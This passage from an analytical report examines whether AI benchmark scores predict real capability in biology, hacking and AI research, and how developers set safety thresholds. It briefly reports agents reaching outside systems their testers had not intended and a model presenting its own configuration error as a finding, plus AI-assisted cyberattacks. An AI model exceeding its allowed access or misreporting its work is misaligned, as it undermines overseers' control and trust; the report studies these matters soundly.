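GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the criteria. The five models tested met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Anyone who tested only how well the models interpret results would have greatly overestimated their ability to run a project.

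The five models mostly failed the same criteria. All five missed 182 of the 406, so someone who consulted all of them would often have got the same wrong answer five times. That agreement would mislead a beginner who took it as reassurance.

Reilly and colleagues also chose five decisions that every model had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had. With these hints, it got all five right. Like the people who needed a hint to connect the fortress story with the tumour puzzle, the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it. The hints came from people who knew the answers, and there was only one run per task, so an ordinary user would probably not do as well. But an experienced scientist could supply such a hint far more often than a beginner. The same model could therefore help the scientist a great deal and the beginner only a little,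 and its score without hints would not describe either case well.

These newer tests have weaknesses too. A laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one, so a model could lose points for a better idea. Gamow Labs also sells this kind of data, so it has an incentive to show that models need more.

A more realistic test doesn't always produce a lower score. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled harmless DNA. All three real experiments worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the test. This is probably because people ran the model's instructions and showed it the error messages until none were left, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work. Three experiments are a small sample, but they show how a test can underestimate what a model and a person can achieve together. The robot also did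 the handling, so this kind of work depends much less on manual skill.

Models still do very well on the older kind of biology test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models on its benchmarks, with no distinct leap. Together with the results on planning, this suggests that knowledge is no longer the main limit on the best models in biology. A gain of a few more points on a knowledge test would therefore be weak evidence of how much more a model could help someone in a laboratory.

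### Checking the tests against the laboratory

Even a large benefit in the laboratory trial would not have shown that benchmark scores predict how much a model helps, because the trial compared AI with no AI and participants could switch between models. To test this, researchers would have to give different groups models with clearly different scores and check whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better. A benchmark that ranked the groups correctly would be useful even if its percentages were very different from the success rates in the laboratory.

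In the post for METR, the trial researcher proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for *LAB-Bench*. Speed is a bigger obstacle than cost, since four new leading models came out while the trial was running. But the researcher adds that once a team has recruited participants, giving them another model to use is straightforward.

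A comparison between models would need many more participants, though. Researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. About 200 per group would be enough to detect a rise from 55% to 69%, the difference Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells. Tasks that about half of beginners can complete are therefore the most practical to start with. Researchers could use the records of each attempt to see whether mistakes came from the advice or the handling.

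## Do software and hacking tests predict cyberattacks and automated AI research?

In the biology trial, people had to carry out a model's advice by hand. In hacking and AI research, the test and the job both happen on a computer, and an AI agent can attempt either without a person in between, so test scores should carry over better to real work. This has been roughly true in hacking. Models began to solve expert-level puzzles in 2025, and about a year later one completed a full attack on a simulated network. In AI research, gains on well-defined tasks have carried over to real work much less evenly.

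### From puzzles to simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on both capture-the-flag puzzles and simulated networks, so its results are the best evidence of how performance on the two is related. No model could solve the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, and it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

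That attack has 32 steps. Before Mythos Preview, the institute had tried it with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computing power, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, and the best single run reached 22. None of the seven models finished. A record of only completed attacks would have shown no successes from seven models and then, two months later, six successes in ten attempts. The step counts showed more than a year in advance that models were getting closer, but not when one would finish.

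The one-year lead time is a single observation, and it depends on when we start measuring. About a year passed between the first time a model solved an expert-level puzzle and the first complete attack. If we measure instead from when a model could solve most of the puzzles, the lead might be close to zero, because Mythos Preview's 73% score and its completed attacks came in the same month. Nobody had specified in advance a puzzle score at which whole attacks would become possible.

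Completion can arrive suddenly because small gains in reliability per step compound over a long task. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of its own 32-step test, and the best American models averaged 28.5. If every step were equally hard and a failure ended the run, an average of 17 would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step and a 25% chance of finishing, and an average of 28.5 to about 99.3% per step and an 80% chance. The difference between 96% and 99.3% would hardly change a puzzle score. Real steps are not equally hard, and a model that always gets stuck at the same place could average 17 steps and never finish.

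Models also completed up to 59% more steps when the institute raised the limit on text per run from 10 million tokens (word fragments) to 100 million. Part of the gap between solving puzzles and carrying out whole attacks therefore depends on how much testers or attackers are willing to spend.

Success also varied with the kind of network. The institute built a second attack, with seven steps, on a simulated industrial control system. In early 2026 the newest models averaged fewer than one and a half of those steps, even though they were solving difficult puzzles. Rising puzzle scores showed that models were getting better at attacks in general, but were a poor guide to which targets they could attack successfully.

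Scores on hacking puzzles have since lost most of their value as a warning, because the best models can now solve them all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Programming tests may still help somewhat in predicting hacking ability, since Kimi K3.1 Pro became far better at exploiting flaws even though its developer had removed hacking material from its training.

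### Real attacks

The three levels do not form a ladder, because AI was used in a real campaign before any model could finish the simulated one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It had detected the campaign in September, seven months before any model finished the British institute's simulated attack.

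The difference arose because the group's members chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each campaign, so Claude never had to complete an attack alone. Skilled groups need help with only some of the steps, so a model can help them carry out attacks before it passes a test that requires it to do everything by itself. Such a test is a better measure of what the model could do for someone with no skills to contribute.

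In several cases in 2026, AI agents got into outside systems that their testers had not meant them to reach, which is evidence that agents can get into real systems outside exercises.

Even so, records of real attacks are a poor way to check any test's predictions. Companies see only the attacks that pass through their own services, and attackers don't publish their failures. The number of attacks also depends on how many people want to attack and how well targets defend themselves. If targets fix their software faster, successful attacks could fall in the same year that a model doubles what attackers are able to do. The order of events is fairly clear, but nobody can yet say how much more damage to expect from a model that scores ten points higher on puzzles or finishes a simulated attack twice as often.

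The British institute's simulated networks also differed from real ones in having no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing the attack shows that a model could probably take over a small, weakly defended network. It is much weaker evidence that the model could take over a bank's network, where a mistake that sets off an alarm at step five may end the attempt.

### What a time horizon is

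The comparable measure for software work, and for the automation of AI research, is METR's time horizon, which appeared earlier as a check on the Rosetta Stone index. METR introduced it in March 2025 because nobody knew what a benchmark score meant in practice. It timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

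chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. So a horizon of 27 hours means that the model completes half the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model works for 27 hours.

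The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The table shows what the curve implies for a 27-hour horizon if β is 0.6, a plausible value chosen here for illustration.

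| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 87% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 15 hours | 62% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

The trend is better established than any one model's time horizon. In January 2026, METR changed its task set, mostly by adding tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

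The longest tasks soon became too easy to tell the best models apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was much too low. If the horizon really was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been nearly 70 hours by November. The 27-hour figure isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks were new and harder and the starting point was so uncertain. But it does show that horizons from different task sets shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

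Two outside analyses tested METR's time horizon trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that, for AI models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm. Some of the early exponential growth was therefore easier to achieve, because going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although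 both are tenfold gains.

### Where the horizon shrinks

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and horizons differ widely between kinds of work. When METR compared several kinds in mid-2025, horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were all between about 50 minutes and a few hours, but those for operating websites and desktop programs by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons for all of these were growing at similar rates. Someone using a programming test to forecast computer use would therefore have predicted the pace of improvement quite well but greatly overestimated the level of ability.

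Task length also matters less when success is hard to define. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

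Even in software, code that passes automatic tests often isn't good enough to use. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but people who reviewed a sample of the passing work found nothing that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged, because of missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports better results from a later study with newer models, in which maintainers rejected about half the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for reasons such as quality and the project's conventions.

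Half of the passing changes were rejected, partly because of the model's limited ability and partly because it had only one attempt and no feedback. A person would normally revise a rejected change when asked.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of people using AI, rather than AI working alone. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Benchmark scores at the time had also suggested that AI would speed up their work.

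METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Tasks now took developers from the original group an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR had little confidence in these figures because some developers had refused to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. Even so, the estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup within a year, which makes the 2025 result unreliable evidence about current models.

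### Two measurements inside organizations

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reports how often its agents complete work that its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On the illustrative curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete 87% of three-hour tasks. The 46% success rate corresponds to a horizon of about two and a half hours, less than a tenth as long.

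Much of that gap may exist because METR usually times people who haven't seen the code before, while OpenAI counts its own researchers' time. In its original study, METR found that such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the software. If the same holds at OpenAI, a job that takes one of its researchers three hours would take an outsider 15 to 54 hours. According to the curve, a 27-hour model has a 35% to 62% chance of completing tasks that long, a range that includes 46%.

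A tenfold gap between a benchmark and real work can therefore arise even if the benchmark is right about the model. An employee who finishes a task in three hours has spent months learning how the company's systems work, and the agent starts without most of that knowledge. The figures may still disagree, because OpenAI's agents aren't necessarily the models with the longest horizons and the curve's slope is a guess.

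In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time. He concludes that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The longer horizons are estimates based on the models' positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measurements by METR, so any error in that conversion would also distort the ratios.

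The 80% standard also makes the comparison fragile. Researchers sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete as described, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of the tasks were like that, even a perfect agent could reach only 80%, and any mistake on the rest would put it below. METR screens its tasks for such faults, but a company's daily work isn't screened. The factor of 33 is therefore much less secure than the 46%, though Naam is right that people have read far too much into the long horizons.

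OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Their average across tasks was more than 20 points away from each of these rates. Both tasks are technical work done on a computer at the same company, so these similarities can't be enough for a software score to predict success at other work.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Employees graded the results against the standard they apply to each other. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. They don't conclude that 65% of the job is automated, because the requirements that models meet may be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment,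 for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Most automatic checks would miss that mistake because the program ran, the data were real and the report was complete. The error was a failure to notice that the result looked wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index predicted the October result on Epoch's work well, but not the result a month later. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had index values of 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and they tied on Epoch's work. A month later, the same companies' newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, again roughly tied on the index. But Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra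 averaged 65% on the work, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also had a higher index value than GPT-6 Astra but did no better on Epoch's work, unless changes between the rounds hid some improvement.

None of the six models in the November round met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the main findings. But two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

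"None met the standard" is a slightly less damning result than it appears, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have learned to do, and models will always do badly on a test that keeps only the tasks they fail. It dropped a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. This problem doesn't affect the 17-point gap between two models with the same index value. The gap's exact size is uncertain because it is based on a few kinds of task that people graded by hand, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an employer can choose between models using one number.

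### From tasks to faster progress

AI's ability to finish research tasks matters for safety mainly because it could speed up AI development, which is one step further removed from what the benchmarks measure. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes 55% of the original time, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the pace would only double. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report, makes the same point about its own figures. It announced that OpenAI had achieved an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under direction, but said OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results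 to pursue.

METR has tried to measure the overall acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration, whereas in April Anthropic had credited human research for the acceleration it had seen up to then.

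If METR is right, the coding benchmarks did predict something important, and agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks can still speed up a company a good deal. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the doubling refers to progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmarks and cannot show whether progress that benchmarks miss has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

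### Checking, retrying and similar settings

The most popular explanation is that scores carry over to tasks whose results can be checked automatically. This fits hacking, where an intruder usually finds out at once whether a step has worked, and it fits the disagreement over checkable and open-ended tasks. Developers can use the same check to train a model, the model can use it to correct itself, and testers can use it to score the result. In its own work, Epoch AI also found that models were better at clearly defined coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment.

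OpenAI's figures fit less well. Code that serves models is easy to check in some respects, since a program can measure whether it runs and how fast, but OpenAI reported its lowest success rate on writing this code. That is most likely because the code has to work with a large existing system under heavy use, and a quick test covers only a little of that. Whether a check exists seems to matter less than whether passing it means the work is finished. An attacker who takes control of a computer has reached the goal, or nearly so, while a maintainer wants more from code than that it passes the automatic tests.

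Tolerance of repeated attempts matters more than people tend to assume. Mythos Preview succeeded at the simulated attack 60% of the time, so three independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one success. For research tasks, three attempts would raise the chance from 46% to 84%, but a researcher would have to read all three to pick out the good one. An attacker doesn't need to do this, because a successful intrusion is obvious. On a network with alert defenders, however, research benefits more from repeated attempts, because the defenders may notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, while a research team can try again the next day.

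Similarity of setting explains much of the rest. Moving from puzzles to a simulated network changed the task's length but not its tools or goal, whereas moving from METR's tasks to OpenAI's added a huge private codebase, colleagues' habits and badly worded requests. Simulated attacks should therefore predict intrusions into small, neglected networks better than intrusions into well-guarded ones. Nobody has tested this directly, and it may be possible to test only in part. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour by AI agents, which used systems available up to mid-2025. They judged that no study's findings would hold up strongly outside its experimental setting, and that for the most dangerous behaviours, researchers may never be able to get findings that would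 hold up without acting irresponsibly.

The three explanations tend to occur together, and there are too few cases to separate them statistically, but their practical consequences are clearer. An employer who gets good work 46% of the time still has to pay someone to check all of it, so that success rate may save little. An attacker with the same success rate who can try a hundred poorly defended targets at almost no cost would break into dozens of them. A model can therefore look unreliable in every study of office work and already be dangerous when used by someone who only needs it to succeed occasionally.

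## How finely must capabilities be measured to decide whether a threshold is crossed?

A developer could decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold by using one overall score, a score for each field, such as biology or hacking, or a score for each step on a path to harm. These options differ in granularity, or how finely they divide abilities. Finer tests cost more and usually measure each ability less precisely, and they are wasted if the developer would make the same decision without them.

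### Matching the test to the threshold

Because testing time is limited, a test that covers more skills measures each one less accurately, a trade-off the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described in 1957. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions about one skill has a margin of error of about three points, which rises to about ten for each skill if the questions are divided among ten skills. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 91 subskills of language models. Dividing the 1,000 questions among all of them would leave 11 per subskill and a margin of about 29 points, too wide to tell a mediocre model from an excellent one.

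Psychologists who study hiring have disagreed about whether to favour broad or narrow personality measures. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 1996) argued that broad measures may be better when an employer wants to predict overall job performance. *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection* (Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson, 1999) took the opposite position.

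Brunswik symmetry, a principle that another psychologist, Werner Wittmann, adapted from Egon Brunswik's work, helps explain such conflicting results. It holds that a predictor works best when it matches the outcome in breadth and content. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence* (Kretzschmar, Spengler and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which openness to new experiences correlated at 0.37 with verbal ability but only 0.08 with numerical ability. Its correlation with general intelligence, a combination of these two abilities and a third, was 0.29. This was lower than the correlation with verbal ability alone because the general score included numerical ability, which had almost nothing to do with openness.

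The choice of test can matter a great deal. Kretzschmar and Nebe (2021), in *Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving*, analysed data on 152 students who had managed a simulated forestry business. Working memory and reasoning explained from 4% to 31% of the variance in the students' results, depending on which tests measured those two abilities.

The one-factor model shows how much it could matter to match an AI test to the outcome it predicts. Suppose every test and task has a loading of 0.7 on general ability. The broad outcome is average performance on ten tasks, and the narrow outcome is performance on one task. A specialized test resembles that task, so the parts of their scores that general ability doesn't explain correlate at 0.5.

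| Predictor | Correlation with the broad outcome | Correlation with the narrow outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| One specialized test | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Each predictor does better on the outcome that matches it. Using both to predict the narrow outcome gives a correlation of about 0.78, so a developer that already has the specialized test gains little from adding the index.

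Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains thresholds of both kinds. The one for automated AI research is broad. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of overall AI progress doubled and automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason. A general index is a suitable measure of overall progress, but it may not be precise enough. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is too uncertain to show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold, and METR's baseline may also differ from the one in the policy. A more precise measure of the overall trend might settle this, but splitting the index into dozens of skills would not.

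The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is narrow. It concerns whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A test of those specialists' work should predict this better than a general index, which averages in many unrelated tasks.

### A model half a standard deviation below the threshold

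Suppose a developer can't test a dangerous ability directly and predicts it from a general index. The prediction puts a new model 1.0 standard deviation above average, and the threshold is at 1.5. In Zhu's leaderboard study, predictions of this kind for economic benchmarks had a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations. The threshold is 0.5 standard deviations above the prediction, or about 1.05 times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 15% chance that the model is already over the threshold.

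The typical error for a dangerous ability could well be larger. If the ability has a loading of only 0.5 on general ability, even a good index would leave a typical error of about 0.88. The table shows the chance that a model is over the threshold in each case.

| Predicted position (threshold at 1.5) | Typical error 0.474 | Typical error 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 28% |
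| 1.25 | 30% | 39% |

A slightly more detailed index would hardly change these figures. Zhu's three factors reduced the typical error to about 0.43, which lowers the chance in the example from 15% to 12%. To reduce the error much further, the developer would need a test of the dangerous ability itself or of a very similar one.

Whether a 15% chance that the model is over the threshold is tolerable depends on how bad it is to leave out safeguards the model needs (a missed danger) compared with adding safeguards it doesn't need (a false alarm). Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed danger does M units, and the chance that the model is over the threshold is p. The expected harm is then 1 − p with safeguards and p × M without them, so adding them is better when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + M). That cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 9% if a missed danger is ten times as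 bad, and 1% if it is a hundred times as bad. At p = 15%, anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm should add the safeguards, even though the model is probably below the threshold.

Vaccaro and colleagues also consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and want safety studies to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They recommend that a study have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This is stricter than the usual 80% chance of detection, but it only makes the two error rates equal. A tester who thought missed dangers were much worse would accept a higher rate of false alarms than of misses.

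### When a finer test is worth its price

In the same example, suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost the developer $10 million and a missed danger would cost $100 million. Without further testing, the best choice is to add safeguards. There is an 85% chance that they are unnecessary, so the expected cost is $8.5 million. Now suppose a direct test detects the ability 95% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If the developer adds safeguards only after a positive result, the expected cost is $0.75 million from misses (0.15 × 0.05 × $100 million) and $0.85 million from false alarms (0.85 × 0.10 × $10 million), or $1.6 million in total. The test saves $6.9 million, so it is worth buying at any price below that.

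The same test is useless if a missed danger is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. After a negative result, there would still be a 0.9% chance that the model was over the threshold, well above the 0.1% cut-off. The developer would add safeguards whatever the result, so it should skip the test or find a more accurate one. This test becomes useless once a missed danger is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm.

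A finer test also adds little when the model is far from the threshold. If the index put the model at 0 instead of 1.0, a perfect test would save less than 0.01. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar rule of thumb among developers. A modest rise in benchmark scores need not trigger a deeper assessment when a model is far from a threshold, because even a large measurement error would not put it near the threshold. A small rise could matter if the model is already close. Some developers also commit in advance to running a fuller assessment after a set increase in performance or a set length of time, however distant the threshold seems.

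The rule works only if we know roughly how far away the threshold is, and scores can rise too quickly for us to know. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model could reach its High level for hacking, which is sensible when one release can cover most of the distance to a threshold.

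### Clearing a model by comparison with an older one

Many developers clear weaker models through what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. They compare a new model with one they have already assessed, usually on benchmarks. They can clear the new model if it is less capable than a model that was safe without special safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that was safe with certain safeguards and will have the same ones.

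Broad scores suit this purpose, and the Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with wider abilities, still distinguish between the best models, and don't depend on how a question is worded. But a model with a lower general score may still be better at the dangerous task. Suppose a developer knows the dangerous ability of both models only through the index, and the new model is half a standard deviation below the old one. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, at 0.474 each, they combine to about 0.67, which leaves a 23% chance that the new model is actually better at the dangerous task. If the developer tested the old model directly, only the new model's error remains and the chance falls to 15%. The comparison is more reliable if the two models were trained in much the same way, because they probably share some of their errors, and less reliable if the new model had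 a lot of extra biology training.

Many benchmarks can't reliably rank the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to separate them reliably. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A two-point difference on such a benchmark doesn't establish that one model is weaker.

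Comparing each model only with the last can also hide a gradual rise in ability. If a developer clears each model because it is only 0.1 standard deviations better than its predecessor, ability will rise by one standard deviation over ten releases. Each model should instead be compared with the most recent one that was tested directly. The Frontier Model Forum adds that experts should look separately at new kinds of ability. A model that can interpret live video of laboratory work might help a novice more than its predecessor did, even if it scored lower on written questions.

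### Ruling an ability out and choosing a safeguard

To declare that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers have to examine the ability itself, elicit it well and cover the different routes to the harm. A comparison or a low index value is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum also advises them to separate failures that a user could easily fix, such as a badly written prompt, from lasting limits on what the model can do.

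The same caution applies to small trials that find no significant difference between people with and without a model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would matter. The laboratory trial with novices would exclude a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one. Whether it showed the models were safe would therefore depend on whether doubling the number of successful novices counts as dangerous, which statistical methods cannot decide.

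Choosing a safeguard usually requires the most detail, because a safeguard acts on a particular step. CSIS recommends protecting the specific barrier that AI is weakening, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or by limiting who can use models with strong hacking skills. An overall biology score doesn't show whether better screening would help. If a bottleneck assessment shows that a model has removed the difficulty of choosing the right pieces of DNA, it becomes more important to catch attackers when they order the DNA. But a company that plans to apply the same restrictions to every dangerous biology question doesn't need to know which step the model has made easier.

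### How developers word their thresholds

Most thresholds describe what a person could do with a model, which no benchmark measures directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", and the European Union's code of practice leaves developers to define their own levels. The table compares them for biology, using Google DeepMind's wording from early 2025.

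| Framework | What crosses the threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | No tests named in advance |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replacing scarce, world-leading expertise for a well-funded team | No tests named in advance |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Test results and expert judgement |
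| Google DeepMind | Significant help that makes an actor with few resources much more able to cause mass deaths | Multiple-choice tests and open-ended probing, in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| EU code of practice | Measurable levels, set by each developer | State-of-the-art evaluations, with lighter testing for some weaker models |

Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" are open to interpretation. A 20% increase in the number of successful novices might be significant to one expert and trivial to another, and a more detailed test would not resolve that disagreement. Anthropic makes its threshold for novel weapons more definite by describing the team, which might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the harm, which would be at least comparable to COVID-19. It also gives an example of a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without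 a fixed baseline, a model could add nothing beyond what its rivals offer and so never cross the threshold, even if all of them had become dangerous together.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers at a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow regardless of its competitors, although it does commit to certain protections against chemical and biological misuse. A flexible standard lets testers drop a benchmark that has become useless, but it also lets a company decide what counts as a strong argument after seeing the results.

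*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High level for hacking vague and notes that it requires "automating" attacks, whereas AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 supports the second criticism, since people still made its main decisions.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. Being unable to rule out an ability is a much easier standard to meet than proving it is present. In the worked example, where the chance of danger is 15%, a developer that required proof would not add safeguards, but one that acted whenever it couldn't rule out the danger would. Two companies with the same threshold and scores could therefore make opposite decisions.

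The EU code lets a developer treat a model as similarly safe to a fully assessed reference model if the new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin, and has no other known difference that would add risk. The second condition matters because benchmarks alone would not reveal an unusual specialized skill.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the narrower of its two biology thresholds, the one for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. His doubt seems justified, because a test of one model gives warning about the next only if partial progress shows up in the score. In hacking, step counts from simulated attacks gave more than a year of such warning. A panel's verdict that a model is weak at inventing new threats includes no such count,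 so the next model could be much stronger without warning.

### The charge that the scores don't support the conclusions

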